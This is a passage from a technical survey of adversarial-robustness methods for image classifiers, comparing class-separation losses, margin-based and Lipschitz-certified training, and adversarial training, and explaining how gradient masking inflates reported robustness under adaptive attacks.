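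Increasing the number of attack steps from 10 to 50 nearly halved the accuracy of the network trained with the centre loss under targeted attack. Pang and colleagues report that 100 and 200 steps brought no further change. They also ran SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs instead of computing them. Accuracy under untargeted SPSA fell from 57% to 37% as the number of samples per estimate rose from 128 to 8,192, close to the 36.0% under ten steps of untargeted PGD. They take this agreement as evidence against gradient masking, and it is fairly good evidence, although both attacks would stall if the loss were flat around the image.

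Other methods model each class's features as a Gaussian with a shape as well as a centre. The large-margin Gaussian mixture loss (L-GM) learns the means and covariances from the data and lowers the correct class's score by a set margin during training. In Pang and colleagues' tests, accuracy with L-GM fell from 37.6% under 10 steps of targeted PGD to 8.9% under 50. GCCS (Gaussian class-conditional simplex) instead sets the target means and covariances in advance. Its loss compares the mean and covariance of each class's features in a training batch with those of a round Gaussian at one corner of a simplex. If training reaches this target, the scatter is equal in all directions, so the Fisher direction coincides with the difference of means.

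### Learned centres and angular margins

According to Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*, the main reason that adversarial perturbations exist is that different classes lie close together in feature space. Their prototype conformity loss gives each class a learned centre c_i and adds the following term for every image:

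‖h(x) − c_y‖ − (1/(C − 1)) Σ_{j≠y} ( ‖h(x) − c_j‖ + ‖c_y − c_j‖ )

Minimising the first distance pulls the features towards their own centre. The distances in the sum are subtracted, so training pushes the features away from the other centres and the centres away from each other. Mustafa and colleagues combine this loss with cross-entropy and apply it at several depths of the network, through small side branches.

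On CIFAR-10, a 110-layer ResNet trained with this loss kept 67.7% accuracy under FGSM and 27.2% under ten steps of PGD, both at an L∞ budget of 0.03. An ordinary network kept 21.4% under FGSM and almost none under PGD. Applying the loss only at the last feature layer reduced accuracy under PGD to 13.6%. Adding attacked images to the training set raised it from 27.2% to 46.7%, with 91.9% accuracy on clean images. At a budget of 0.02, this combination reached 58.5%, compared with 48.5% for the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues.

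Mustafa and colleagues checked for gradient masking. Iterative attacks beat FGSM, attacks with full access to the network beat attacks transferred from another network, and larger budgets lowered accuracy, as expected when gradients aren't masked. An attack on the combined loss did about as well as one on cross-entropy alone, leaving 27.1% accuracy. But each PGD step covered only a tenth of the budget, so ten steps could barely move an image from the centre of the allowed region to its edge. The centre loss of Pang and colleagues had lost much of its apparent robustness when the attack was extended from 10 to 50 steps.

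The prototype conformity loss doesn't limit how large the distances can become. Doubling every feature and centre doubles the loss. Once the classes are well apart, the loss is negative, so doubling everything lowers it. The loss therefore rewards a network for scaling up its features, though other parts of training may limit this.

Angular-margin losses remove that reward. CosFace (2018) and ArcFace (2019), both developed for face recognition, scale the features and the weight vectors to fixed lengths, so each logit depends only on the angle θ_i between the features and the weight vector of class i. During training, both lower the logit of the correct class, y. CosFace subtracts a constant from cos θ_y, and ArcFace adds a constant to θ_y before taking the cosine. To reach a low loss, the features must be closer in angle to the correct class's weight vector than to any other, by a margin.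 Park and colleagues found that ordinary classifiers already decide mostly by angle, so these losses widen a gap that the network already uses.

Angular losses depend only on the angles between vectors, so the clusters can rotate together without changing the loss. *Class-Conditional Activation Regularization (CCAR)* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) treats this as a weakness and ties each class to particular coordinates.

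### A block of coordinates for each class

CCAR divides the features into consecutive blocks of equal size, one per class. With 512 features and 100 classes, each class gets five coordinates, and the remaining twelve belong to no class. For an image of class y, a mask of zeros and ones hides the class's own block and selects everything else. The penalty is the average squared activation in the selected coordinates:

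(1/n_y) Σ_{j outside block y} h_j(x)²

n_y is the number of coordinates outside the block, 507 in this example. The training loss is cross-entropy plus three times this penalty. If the penalty reached zero, the features of different classes would be exactly perpendicular. With 100 classes, the angle between class means in a simplex is only about half a degree wider than a right angle.

Samanta and colleagues connect the penalty to the Fisher ratio, which they compute from total variances. The expected penalty for a class is proportional to

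tr(PΣ_yP) + ‖Pμ_y‖²

where Σ_y is the covariance of the class's features, μ_y is their mean, and P keeps only the coordinates outside the block. If the mean already lies inside the block, the second term vanishes, and lowering the penalty means removing scatter outside the block. This shrinks the denominator of the Fisher ratio.

Samanta and colleagues describe this as equivalent to maximising the ratio, but their theorem does not establish this. The ratio also depends on the scatter inside each block and the distance between the means, which the penalty does not control. The ratio did rise on CIFAR-100, from 0.77 with cross-entropy to 2.44 with CCAR.

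The CCAR paper tests robustness with an 18-layer ResNet on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The tests used Gaussian noise, FGSM at budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, and 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. CCAR did better than cross-entropy under noise and FGSM, but about the same under PGD. The paper reports no C&W attack, no gradient-free attack, no attack transferred from another network, and no comparison with adversarial training.

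The networks in these tests were also trained on data with 40% of the labels wrong, which favours CCAR even without an attack. Samanta and colleagues ran a separate test with the same share of wrong labels, training a new last layer on each network's features. Accuracy on clean images was 80.5% for CCAR and 76.2% for cross-entropy. Some of CCAR's lead under noise and FGSM may come from this difference.

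On ImageNet-100, the penalty made the class clusters more compact and left the coordinates of different blocks largely uncorrelated, much as intended, but there was no clear gain against the strongest attack. Samanta and colleagues suggest that their method does not alter the network's local curvature in a way that resists iterative attacks. But even if the network had no curvature, widely separated features could still come from inputs that are close together.

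### From feature margin to input margin

Let m be the feature margin of an image. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the feature map, the most that the features can move per unit of change in the input:

‖h(x′) − h(x)‖ ≤ L‖x′ − x‖ for all inputs x and x′

To change the label, an attacker has to move the features by at least the feature margin m, which takes an input change of at least m/L, where L is the Lipschitz constant. A feature margin of 5 and a Lipschitz constant of 100 therefore guarantee an input margin of only 0.05. Rescaling every feature by ten, as described earlier, raises m to 50 and L to 1,000, so neither the guarantee nor the actual input margin changes.

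The true input margin may be much larger than m/L, because L reflects the most sensitive direction at the most sensitive point, so a low m/L doesn't prove that a network is vulnerable. A large m doesn't show that it is robust either, because L may have grown just as much.

Fixing the lengths of the features rules out simple rescaling, but a network can also separate its classes by becoming steeper between them. Suppose that the input is a single number, with one class between 0.1 and 1 and the other between −1 and −0.1, and that the only feature is

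h(x) = 5 · tanh(kx)

With k = 1, the features of the positive class run from about 0.5 to 3.8. With k = 50, they are all within 0.001 of 5, and those of the negative class are equally close to −5. A loss that pulls the two classes towards centres at 5 and −5 would be almost zero, and the Fisher ratio would be very large. But the boundary is still at x = 0, so an attacker can still change the predicted class of an input at 0.1 by moving it just over 0.1. For that input, raising k from 1 to 50 increases the feature margin tenfold but increases L from 5 to 250, so the guarantee m/L falls from about 0.1 to 0.02.

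The steep version would also appear robust when tested with a gradient attack. For inputs above about 0.2, 32-bit arithmetic rounds tanh(50x) to exactly 1, so the computed gradient is zero. PGD then has no direction to follow, even though the boundary is no further away than before. Training that gathers features tightly around fixed centres can therefore cause gradient masking unintentionally.

The CCAR paper's main robustness guarantee stops at the feature margin. Its corollary on certified robustness states that a perturbation δ cannot change the label if it is shorter than

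τ = min_{k≠y} (w_y·h) / ‖w_y − w_k‖

In the proof, the attacker adds δ to the features h, not to the image. Samanta and colleagues assume that the features and the weight vectors lie entirely inside their own blocks and that there are no biases, so the logit of every wrong class is zero. τ is then the feature margin to the nearest wrong class. A similar statement holds for any network with a linear last layer, with or without blocks. To turn τ into a limit on pixel changes, they would need a bound on L, which the paper doesn't provide. Their lemma on random noise has the same limitation because it covers noise added to the features, while their experiments add noise to the image.

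Mustafa and colleagues deal more directly with changes to the input. They consider the set of features an attacker can reach from an image within the budget ε, and define λ as the greatest distance from the centre of this set to any point in it. If the closest images of different classes are more than 2λ apart in feature space, their sets do not overlap, and a boundary can pass between them. The condition is sensible, but λ can be as large as Lε, so it grows whenever the network becomes more sensitive. The prototype conformity loss pushes the classes apart but does not limit λ.

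Unlike prototype conformity loss, which favours larger features, CCAR's penalty favours smaller ones. Dividing every feature by ten divides the penalty by 100, and larger weights in the last layer can restore the logits. Rescaling the features in either direction does not move the decision boundary in pixel space.

### Measuring separation against sensitivity

Rozenberg and colleagues raised this objection in 2019. They warn that a network can give a false sense of separability if its features travel large distances in response to tiny input changes, and call it "meaningless to enlarge the embedding margin alone without bounding the Jacobian". The embedding margin, η, is their term for the smallest distance between the features of two examples from different classes. They measure sensitivity with the Jacobian J, and estimate that a successful perturbation δ has to satisfy

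‖δ‖ ≥ η / ‖J‖

Here ‖J‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of J. It is at least as large as the network's strongest amplification at that input.

Their method, MadNet, tries to raise η and lower ‖J‖ together. Training takes images in pairs and adds three terms to cross-entropy:

(s − cos(h₁, h₂))² + V + 0.01‖J‖

The target s is 1 if the two images belong to the same class and 0 if they don't, so the first term turns the features of different classes perpendicular to each other. Rozenberg and colleagues chose the cosine because distances between clusters have no upper limit. V is the average distance of the features from their class mean, and it makes each class more compact. The last term is the remedy for sensitivity. (The formula shows V and ‖J‖ once, but training applies them to both images.)

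They compared MadNet with the figures that Mustafa and colleagues had published, using ten steps of PGD:

| Dataset and L∞ budget | Ordinary network | Prototype conformity | MadNet | Prototype conformity, adversarial training | MadNet, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.01 | 0% | 60.1% | 68.8% | 75.7% | 85.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.02 | 0% | 39.3% | 55.2% | 58.5% | 60.2% |
| CIFAR-100, 0.01 | 1% | 38.9% | 33.5% | 44.0% | 63.1% |

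The comparison slightly favours MadNet because Rozenberg and colleagues attacked only images that the network had classified correctly. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 94.2%, so 55.2% accuracy on those images corresponds to about 52% of all test images. The perturbation budgets are also smaller than the usual 8/255 (about 0.031). Some of the resistance to C&W came from a cap on the largest pixel change. Without the cap, accuracy under the strongest C&W setting on CIFAR-10 fell from 81.2% to 61.5%, even with adversarial training.

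These results do not show how much the Jacobian penalty contributed. When Rozenberg and colleagues compared versions of the network with and without parts of the loss, they measured how well the features clustered, not how well each version withstood attacks. The loss also adds its terms instead of dividing η by ‖J‖. Shrinking every feature lowers both V and ‖J‖, but it shrinks η by the same factor as ‖J‖, so η/‖J‖, which is supposed to measure robustness, stays the same.

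The estimate η/‖J‖ can also be far from the true input margin, as the tanh example shows. With k = 1, the closest features of the two classes are about 1.0 apart, and the slope at x = 0.1 is about 4.95. The formula gives a minimum perturbation of 0.2, twice the true distance of 0.1, because an attacker only has to reach the boundary, not the nearest example of the other class. With k = 50, the features are 10 apart and the slope at the same input is about 0.045, so the formula gives roughly 220, although the true distance is still 0.1.

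The second error arises because the Jacobian describes the network only at the input. The steep curve is almost flat where the training data lie and rises steeply only in the gap between the classes, so a penalty on the slope at training inputs would be smaller for it than for the gentle curve. Rozenberg and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate ignores how the Jacobian changes nearby and suggest adding a term for the second derivatives. A defender can avoid the approximation by bounding L over the whole input space or by enlarging the input margin directly.

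## Training that enlarges the distance from input to decision boundary

The input margin of a linear classifier can be computed as a simple fraction, but computing it exactly for a deep network is intractable. Methods that enlarge a deep network's margin therefore use a substitute, such as a gradient-based estimate or a lower bound that holds against every possible attack. Whether the real margin grows depends on how closely the substitute tracks it.

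### An estimate from the gradient

Write g(x) = z_y(x) − z_j(x) for the logit gap between the correct class y and a wrong class j. For a small perturbation δ,

g(x + δ) ≈ g(x) + ∇g(x)·δ

and the attacker reaches the boundary when the right-hand side is zero. Suppose the L_p norm measures the budget. The largest value of ∇g(x)·δ over all perturbations of length 1 is, by definition, the dual norm of the gradient, ‖∇g(x)‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. A perturbation of length d can therefore lower the gap by at most d‖∇g(x)‖_q, and the shortest one that closes it has length

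d ≈ g(x) / ‖∇g(x)‖_q

The L2 norm is its own dual, and the dual of L∞ is L1. A linear classifier has the same gradient everywhere, so the estimate is exact and gives the two formulas derived earlier, with ‖w‖₂ and ‖w‖₁ in the denominator.

Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, turn the estimate into a loss:

max{ 0, γ − g(x)/‖∇g(x)‖_q }

An image has no penalty once its estimated margin reaches the threshold γ. If the network misclassifies the image, g is negative and the penalty exceeds γ. Elsayed and colleagues sum the penalty over the wrong classes or take its maximum. They can also apply it at a hidden layer by replacing x with that layer's activations. At the last layer of features, the gradient of g is w_y − w_j, so the estimate is exactly the feature margin.

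Multiplying every logit by ten leaves the ratio unchanged, so a network should not be able to lower the loss by rescaling its logits. In training, however, Elsayed and colleagues treated the denominator as a constant to avoid computing second derivatives. Each update is then computed as if only the gap could change, so scaling up the logits appears to lower the loss. On MNIST, they found little difference in accuracy with and without this shortcut.

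A more serious weakness, which MadNet's estimate shares, is that the gradient describes the network only at the image itself. If the logit gap is the earlier 5 · tanh(kx) and the input is 0.1, the estimated margin is 0.101 with k = 1 but about 110 with k = 50. A loss with γ = 1 would therefore penalise the gentle curve but not the steep one, although the true margin is 0.1 for both. This is a practical worry because Elsayed and colleagues set γ to 200 or 1,000 on MNIST. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, as the attack budgets suggest, no two MNIST images can be more than 28 apart in L2, so at the input layer only a greatly inflated estimate could have brought the L2 penalty to zero.

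The trained networks resisted the paper's attacks, FGSM and its iterative version. On ImageNet, at a budget of 0.1, accuracy under FGSM was 44%, compared with 33% for an ordinary network. On MNIST, one of the margin networks outperformed the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. But the ImageNet attack was a weak test, since it left an undefended network with 33% accuracy. In *MMA Training*, Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) judged that methods based on first-order estimates had not achieved strong robustness, because local information often gives an inaccurate margin.

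### A radius that no attack can cross

A Lipschitz constant limits how steep the network can be anywhere, so a distance bound based on it holds even if the network is flat near an image and steeper farther away. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) uses such a constant to certify a radius around each image within which no perturbation can change the predicted label.

Let L limit how far the list of logits can move per unit of L2 change in the input. If a perturbation δ moves the correct logit by a₁ and some wrong logit by a₂, then

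√(a₁² + a₂²) ≤ L‖δ‖₂

The gap between the two logits shrinks by at most |a₁| + |a₂|. Under this limit, that sum is largest when a₁ and a₂ are equal in size, and it is then √2 · L‖δ‖₂. If M is the gap between the correct logit and the highest wrong one, the label cannot change as long as

‖δ‖₂ < M / (√2 L)

With M = 5 and L = 10, for example, the certified radius is 0.35. The proof makes no assumption about how the attacker finds δ, so it also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. The share of test images with a correct label and a certified radius at least as large as the budget is a lower limit on true robust accuracy, where an attack gives only an upper one. (In their experiments, Tsuzuku and colleagues used a variant that applies the m/L argument to the features before the last layer.)

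Finding the exact Lipschitz constant of a large network takes too much computation, but an upper bound can be built from the constants of its layers. The bound multiplies the constants of successive layers and adds those of branches whose outputs are summed. For a linear layer, the constant is the largest singular value, which can be estimated during training with about as much computation as one more image per batch.

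Their training method adds √2 · cL to every wrong logit before computing the loss, where c is the radius the defender wants. The correct logit is then the largest only if the image's certified radius exceeds c. Multiplying all the logits by ten also multiplies the added term by ten, so rescaling doesn't increase the certified radius. If c is too large, the best solution is a network that gives the same output for every image.

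Layer-by-layer bounds on the Lipschitz constant L can be very loose. In an ordinary network for 28 × 28 images, the bound was about 40 times the largest slope that Tsuzuku and colleagues could find, and the median certified radius was 0.012. After Lipschitz-margin training, the bound was 1.42 times the largest slope found, and the median certified radius rose to 1.02, slightly more than the median perturbation of 0.97 with which the DeepFool attack fooled the ordinary network. The certificate is weaker against L∞ attacks, because an L2 radius of 1.02 guarantees safety only up to 0.036 in L∞. A slower method by Kolter and Wong had certified over 94% of examples at an L∞ radius of 0.1 on the same architecture.

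Tsuzuku and colleagues also trained a 16-layer network on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, and attacked it with 100 iterations of C&W:

| Training | Clean accuracy | L2 budget 0.2 | L2 budget 0.5 | L2 budget 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 98.3% | 72.4% | 21.0% | 2.0% |
| Parseval network | 98.3% | 71.4% | 17.9% | 0.9% |
| Spectral norm regularisation | 98.3% | 73.7% | 20.4% | 1.4% |
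| Lipschitz-margin training | 96.4% | 86.9% | 55.1% | 17.7% |

Parseval networks and spectral norm regularisation also constrain the weight matrices, but they did barely better than weight decay. Tsuzuku and colleagues attribute this to batch normalisation, which rescales activations between layers and so cancelled the constraint. Their own bound accounts for batch normalisation.

More than half of the images withstood C&W on this network at a budget of 0.5, but the median certified radius was only about 0.029. A modified version of the network reached a median of more than 0.08, but its clean accuracy fell to 86%. The true margins probably lie between the certified radii and the distances at which C&W succeeded, a range left wide by running C&W only once, without random restarts.

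### Using an attack to find the boundary

MMA (max-margin adversarial) training, the method of Ding and colleagues, looks for the boundary itself. For each correctly classified image, an attack searches for δ*, the shortest perturbation that changes the label. The length of δ* is the input margin d, and training lowers

max{ 0, d_max − d }

For misclassified images, training lowers the ordinary loss instead.

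The difficulty is that d depends on the network's parameters θ only indirectly, through the position of the boundary. Let ℓ be the highest wrong logit minus the correct one, so that ℓ is zero at x + δ*. If a change in θ makes ℓ negative there, that point is no longer on the boundary, and the nearest boundary point has moved further away. For smooth networks and an L2 budget, the rate is

∇_θ d = −∇_θ ℓ(x + δ*) / ‖∇_x ℓ(x + δ*)‖₂

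Lowering the loss at x + δ* is therefore enough to enlarge the margin. Ding and colleagues prove a weaker version of this for networks and norms that aren't smooth. The slope in the denominator plays the same role as in the first-order estimate, but it is measured at the boundary rather than at the image, so flatness around the image no longer inflates the result.

Finding δ* exactly is intractable, so Ding and colleagues run PGD with a budget stored for each image, then search along the direction it finds for the point where the label changes. The distance to that point becomes the image's next budget. That distance is only an upper limit on the margin, so training can go wrong if PGD misses a closer boundary point. They saw signs of this when they trained only on boundary points and misclassified images, which made the loss around the images so flat that PGD worked less well. Adding the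 loss on clean images, with a weight of one third, made the loss surface steeper again.

Their analysis also explains what ordinary adversarial training does to margins. Adversarial training with a fixed budget ε solves

min over θ of the average of max_{‖δ‖≤ε} L(x + δ, y)

When ε is no larger than an image's margin, lowering this worst loss raises a lower limit on the margin. When ε exceeds the margin, the worst point is already beyond the boundary, and lowering the loss there does not necessarily move the boundary away from the image. In a test on 500 CIFAR-10 training images with L2 attacks, 37.8% had margins below 0.05 after adversarial training at a budget of 2.5, compared with 20.4% after MMA training with d_max = 3.

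### Adversarial training as the standard of comparison

A new regulariser has to beat adversarial training, because ordinary networks have almost no robust accuracy and are easy to improve on. Ding and colleagues made this comparison on CIFAR-10. For every image, they combined ten randomly started PGD attacks on the network with hundreds transferred from other networks, and counted the image as robust only if all of them failed. The results under L∞ attacks were:

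| Training | Clean accuracy | Budget 4/255 | Budget 8/255 | Budget 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training at 8/255 | 85.1% | 67.7% | 46.5% | 12.3% |
| Adversarial training at 16/255 | 68.9% | 58.0% | 46.1% | 22.7% |
| Adversarial training at 24/255 | 10.9% | 10.6% | 10.3% | 10.0% |
| Adversarial training, budget rising to 24/255 | 58.4% | 49.1% | 41.1% | 23.8% |
| MMA, d_max = 12/255 | 88.6% | 68.0% | 43.4% | 11.5% |
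| MMA, d_max = 32/255 | 84.4% | 64.8% | 47.2% | 18.9% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 71.0% | 52.9% | 18.2% |

At 8/255, the better MMA network led the best adversarially trained one by less than a point and trailed TRADES by almost six. MMA's advantage is that the defender doesn't have to guess the right budget. Adversarial training at 24/255 failed completely, while MMA with a threshold of 32/255 still produced a usable network. Adversarial training at 24/255 did work when the budget was raised gradually from zero over the first 50 epochs, as expected from the margin analysis. A gradient-free attack on 100 images found no adversarial examples that PGD had missed, which is some evidence against gradient masking.

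Accuracy under attack has since risen considerably. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests networks with AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, and also records lower results when a stronger attack is known. In early April 2026, its leading CIFAR-10 network against L∞ attacks had 93.7% clean accuracy and 73.7% robust accuracy. The usual budget for this test is 8/255, at which a 2019 network has 59.5% robust accuracy. The 2026 leader is an adversarially trained network from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), a very large model trained with 300 million synthetic images. Its size and training data make a direct comparison with the much earlier MMA networks unfair, but its score shows how far adversarial training can go without a separate margin penalty.

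The second-place entry shows how little a geometric addition may contribute at this level. *MeanSparse* (2024) adds an operation to the leading network that suppresses small variations in its activations. This version scored 75.3% under AutoAttack, an apparent gain of 1.6 points. Under an attack that used an approximate gradient for the added operation, it scored 73.1%, slightly below the original network's score.

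Robustness is also much harder to achieve with more classes. On CIFAR-100, the leading network on RobustBench had 75.2% clean accuracy and 42.7% robust accuracy after training on 50 million synthetic images.

The Lipschitz-margin certificates from 2018 cover perturbations much smaller than a change of 8/255 to every colour value. On a CIFAR-10 or SVHN image, that change has an L2 distance of 1.74, about 60 times the median radius that Tsuzuku and colleagues certified for their first SVHN network. Later certified defences include randomised smoothing, in which a classifier labels many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. Its guarantee comes from the noise and does not require a bound for each layer of the network.

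### Matching the penalty to the attack

Defenders can also combine adversarial training with a penalty on the weights, and the best penalty depends on the attack. An L∞ attack of size ε can change a linear classifier's score by up to ε‖w‖₁, where w is the weight vector. In 1,000 dimensions, weight vectors with an L2 norm of 1 can have an L1 norm anywhere from 1 to about 32. An L2 penalty is the same for all of these classifiers, although an attacker can shift the scores of some about 32 times as far as those of others.

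Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024), in *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, calculate how much this matters. They extend the Gaussian teacher model that Tanner and colleagues used. A linear classifier learns by adversarial training with the added penalty

λ Σ_i |w_i|^r

where r = 2 gives the usual L2 penalty and r = 1 the L1 penalty. They derive exact error rates in the limit where the number of examples n and the number of dimensions both grow while their ratio stays fixed, and they choose the best λ for each r.

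With few examples per dimension and an L∞ budget of 0.2, the L1 penalty gave the lowest robust error. Its advantage came from a lower boundary error, meaning the errors that occur only under attack. As the number of examples per dimension approached zero, this error vanished under the L1 penalty but not under penalties with r = 2 or r = 3. The gap between L1 and L2 was widest when data were scarce and the budget was large.

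A general bound explains why both conditions matter. The difference between a classifier's robust error on its training data and on new data is at most a sum of terms, one of which is

(ε/√n) · max ‖w‖_*

Here ‖·‖_* is the dual of the attack norm, and the maximum runs over all weight vectors the penalty allows. The term grows with the attack budget and shrinks as the number of examples increases. Penalising the dual norm limits the term directly. Vilucchio and colleagues caution that such bounds may not be tight, but the exact calculations agree with the bounds.

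The dual norm is not always the best penalty. With no attack, r = 2 works best on these Gaussian data. With one example per dimension, the best r falls smoothly from 2 towards 1 as the budget grows, so an intermediate value works best for a moderate budget. If the attacker can move inputs further in some directions than in others, the dual norm is again the best of the penalties compared. It penalises weights most heavily in the directions where the attacker can move inputs furthest.

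These results concern linear classifiers, and Vilucchio and colleagues leave nonlinear models to later work. Elsayed and colleagues' experiments on networks give these results only mixed support. On MNIST, the version trained with L∞ margins, which use the L1 norm of the gradient, did best against L∞ attacks. On CIFAR-10, the version trained with L1 margins also did well.

### DeepDefense and the direction of the gradient

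A regulariser can act on the direction of the gradient instead of its size. In *DeepDefense* (2025), Lin, Yeap and Kiringa try to make the gradient at each layer point the same way as the activations. If F_i is the activation vector at layer i and L_task is the ordinary loss, they minimise

L_task + Σ_i β_i ( 1 − cos(F_i, ∇_{F_i} L_task) )

where β_i sets the strength of the penalty at layer i.

Lin and colleagues start with a network whose loss gradient is exactly parallel to the input x. A small perturbation perpendicular to x then leaves the loss unchanged to first order. They assume that perpendicular perturbations are the harmful ones, because moving along x mainly strengthens or weakens what is already in the image.

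The attacker can move in any direction, including along x. Under an L2 budget, a small step of length ε along the gradient raises the loss by about ε‖∇L_task‖₂ whichever way the gradient points, and the cosine does not measure the gradient's length. Alignment therefore protects an image only if moving along x cannot change the label. Under an L∞ budget, the attack on a perfectly aligned network would add ε · sign(x), which is generally not a multiple of x and so changes more than the contrast.

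The argument also depends on the gradient with respect to the pixels being parallel to the image, and the training does not ensure this because the penalty aligns gradients with the activations of hidden layers. This alignment also carried over poorly to new images. The target cosine on training images was about 0.93, but the average at the first layer on test images was about 0.54, which leaves about 71% of the gradient's squared length at right angles to the activations.

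Lin and colleagues compared a small CIFAR-10 network trained in this way with an ordinary one and an adversarially trained one. They attacked only images that all the networks classified correctly. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and Square is a search that uses no gradients. Average accuracies over five training runs were:

| Attack | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | DeepDefense |
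|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 27.4% | 53.2% | 77.9% |
| PGD | 8.3% | 24.6% | 74.6% |
| Square | 8.1% | 27.9% | 57.3% |
| APGD | 0.1% | 42.5% | 57.8% |
| Targeted APGD | 0.0% | 28.0% | 19.4% |
| AutoAttack | 86.3% | 87.5% | 86.5% |

The AutoAttack results cannot come from the same test as the other rows. AutoAttack includes versions of APGD and Square, so at the same budget it should do at least as well as either, yet it left the undefended network with 86.3% accuracy, while targeted APGD reduced it to zero. The settings of the other attacks may also have differed, since the adversarially trained network kept more accuracy under APGD than under PGD, which is usually the weaker attack. Lin and colleagues say each attack had the same settings for every network, but their table omits the budgets.

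DeepDefense's large lead over adversarial training under PGD disappears under targeted APGD. Square, which doesn't use gradients, also reduced DeepDefense's accuracy by 17 points more than PGD did, a common sign of gradient masking. DeepDefense kept twice the accuracy of adversarial training under Square, so masking may not account for the whole gain. But across all the attacks that Lin and colleagues ran, the lowest accuracy was 19.4% for DeepDefense and 21.6% for adversarial training, a difference well within the variation between training runs.

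Lin and colleagues also report that attacks such as DeepFool needed perturbations 20 to 30 times larger to fool DeepDefense than to fool other networks. DeepFool follows a linear approximation of the network, so the size of the perturbation it finds is only an upper limit on the input margin. They say the perturbations were large because DeepFool searches along the input's own direction, in which most networks are naturally robust. If so, the boundary may be much closer in other directions.

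## How adaptive attacks break separation and margin defences

DeepDefense kept 75% accuracy under PGD but only 19% under a targeted attack from the same family. Such gaps are common among separation and margin defences. They usually mean that the weaker attack stopped getting useful gradients even though adversarial examples still existed within the perturbation budget. The cause and the remedy differ between defences.

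### Gradient masking and its warning signs

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018 and found that seven relied on gradient masking. Some used an operation that had no useful derivative, or rounding errors corrupted the derivative. Others randomised the network or its input, so a single gradient computation gave the attacker little information. In the rest, the computation was so deep that gradients vanished or exploded. None of the nine used a class-separation loss, but the same problems later appeared in defences that did.

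Thermometer encoding replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes six ones and four zeros. The derivative of this step function is zero almost everywhere. At an L∞ budget of 0.031 on CIFAR-10, the original paper reported 50% accuracy without adversarial training and 80% with it. The re-evaluation used BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation), which computes the output with the encoding but the gradient with a smooth approximation of it. This lowered the two figures to 0% and 30%. Adversarial training alone gave 47% accuracy under attack, so adding the encoding made the network less robust. The combined network had trained against a weak attack and had not learned to resist a stronger one.

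Adversarial examples computed on a different network had already lowered accuracy to 67%, while the attack with full access lowered it only to 80%. An attacker with full access can always reuse the other network's examples, so the full-access attack must have missed many, which was an early sign of the problem. Mustafa and colleagues checked for other signs of masking, but it is also likely if random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss.

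Very large budgets provide a simple test of reported robustness. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an L∞ budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey. A classifier gives that grey image one label, so with ten equally common classes its true robust accuracy can't exceed 10%. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that the reported accuracy of one defence was nearly 40% at this budget. The defence gave each class a binary codeword and chose the class whose codeword was nearest to the outputs of several networks. Its implementation applied a sigmoid, a logarithm, a softmax and another logarithm in turn, which made the gradients numerically unstable. When Tramèr and colleagues removed the unneeded steps, attacked the logits directly and targeted every wrong class in turn, accuracy at a budget of 0.031 fell from the reported 57% to under 5%.

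Masking can also arise without any such component. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, trained a ResNet-18 on FGSM examples with a budget of 16/255. The network correctly classified 71% of clean images and 88.5% of images attacked with FGSM at that budget, but none of those attacked with PGD. In networks like this, the loss rises sharply near the image and then falls, so a single large step overshoots the peak. Gomes argues for treating masking as a matter of degree, and the gap between PGD and stronger attacks does vary widely between defences.

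### How a softmax can hide the gradient

Suppose a network has two classes and gives the correct class y a logit 110 higher than the wrong class j. With softmax probabilities p_y and p_j, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the pixels is

∇L = −(1 − p_y)∇z_y + p_j∇z_j = p_j(∇z_j − ∇z_y)

The bracket is the gradient of the logit gap, and p_j only scales it. In exact arithmetic the scale would not affect FGSM or L∞ PGD, which use only the sign of each entry. But p_j is about e⁻¹¹⁰, or 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁸, and the smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can represent is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵. The computer therefore rounds p_j to zero and p_y to one, so every entry of the loss gradient is exactly zero and PGD stays at its starting point. The gradient of the logit gap is still usable, because it doesn't depend on the probabilities.

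Rounding distorts the gradient well before this point. Once the lead passes about 17, 1 − p_y rounds to zero, but p_j is still large enough to store. The computed gradient then contains only the second term, so it directs the attack to raise the wrong logit but not to lower the correct one.

In the Max-Mahalanobis networks of Pang and colleagues, the correct class's logit can realistically exceed the others by about 110. Each logit is minus half the squared distance from the features to a class centre. With ten classes and centres of length 10, any two centres are 14.9 apart, so an image whose features lie at the correct centre has a logit of 0 for that class and −111 for every other class. On a network trained with the centre loss, Tramèr and colleagues found a top logit near 0 and the others near −200, which is closer to the full squared distance of 222 than to half of it. The gradient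 of the gap between two logits with respect to the features is the difference between the two centres, and its length is the same wherever the features are. Training features to gather around their centres therefore saturates the softmax without removing the direction an attacker needs.

Dividing all the logits by a constant restores the cross-entropy gradient without changing any predicted label. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tried this on a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues. With the original logits, nearly every gradient entry was zero and PGD had almost no effect. Rescaling the logits alone gave a much more accurate estimate of the network's robustness.

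### A loss that ignores the scale of the logits

Choosing the right constant for each network would be awkward, so Croce and Hein built the scaling into the attack. Their difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss, which the attacker maximises, is

DLR(x, y) = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

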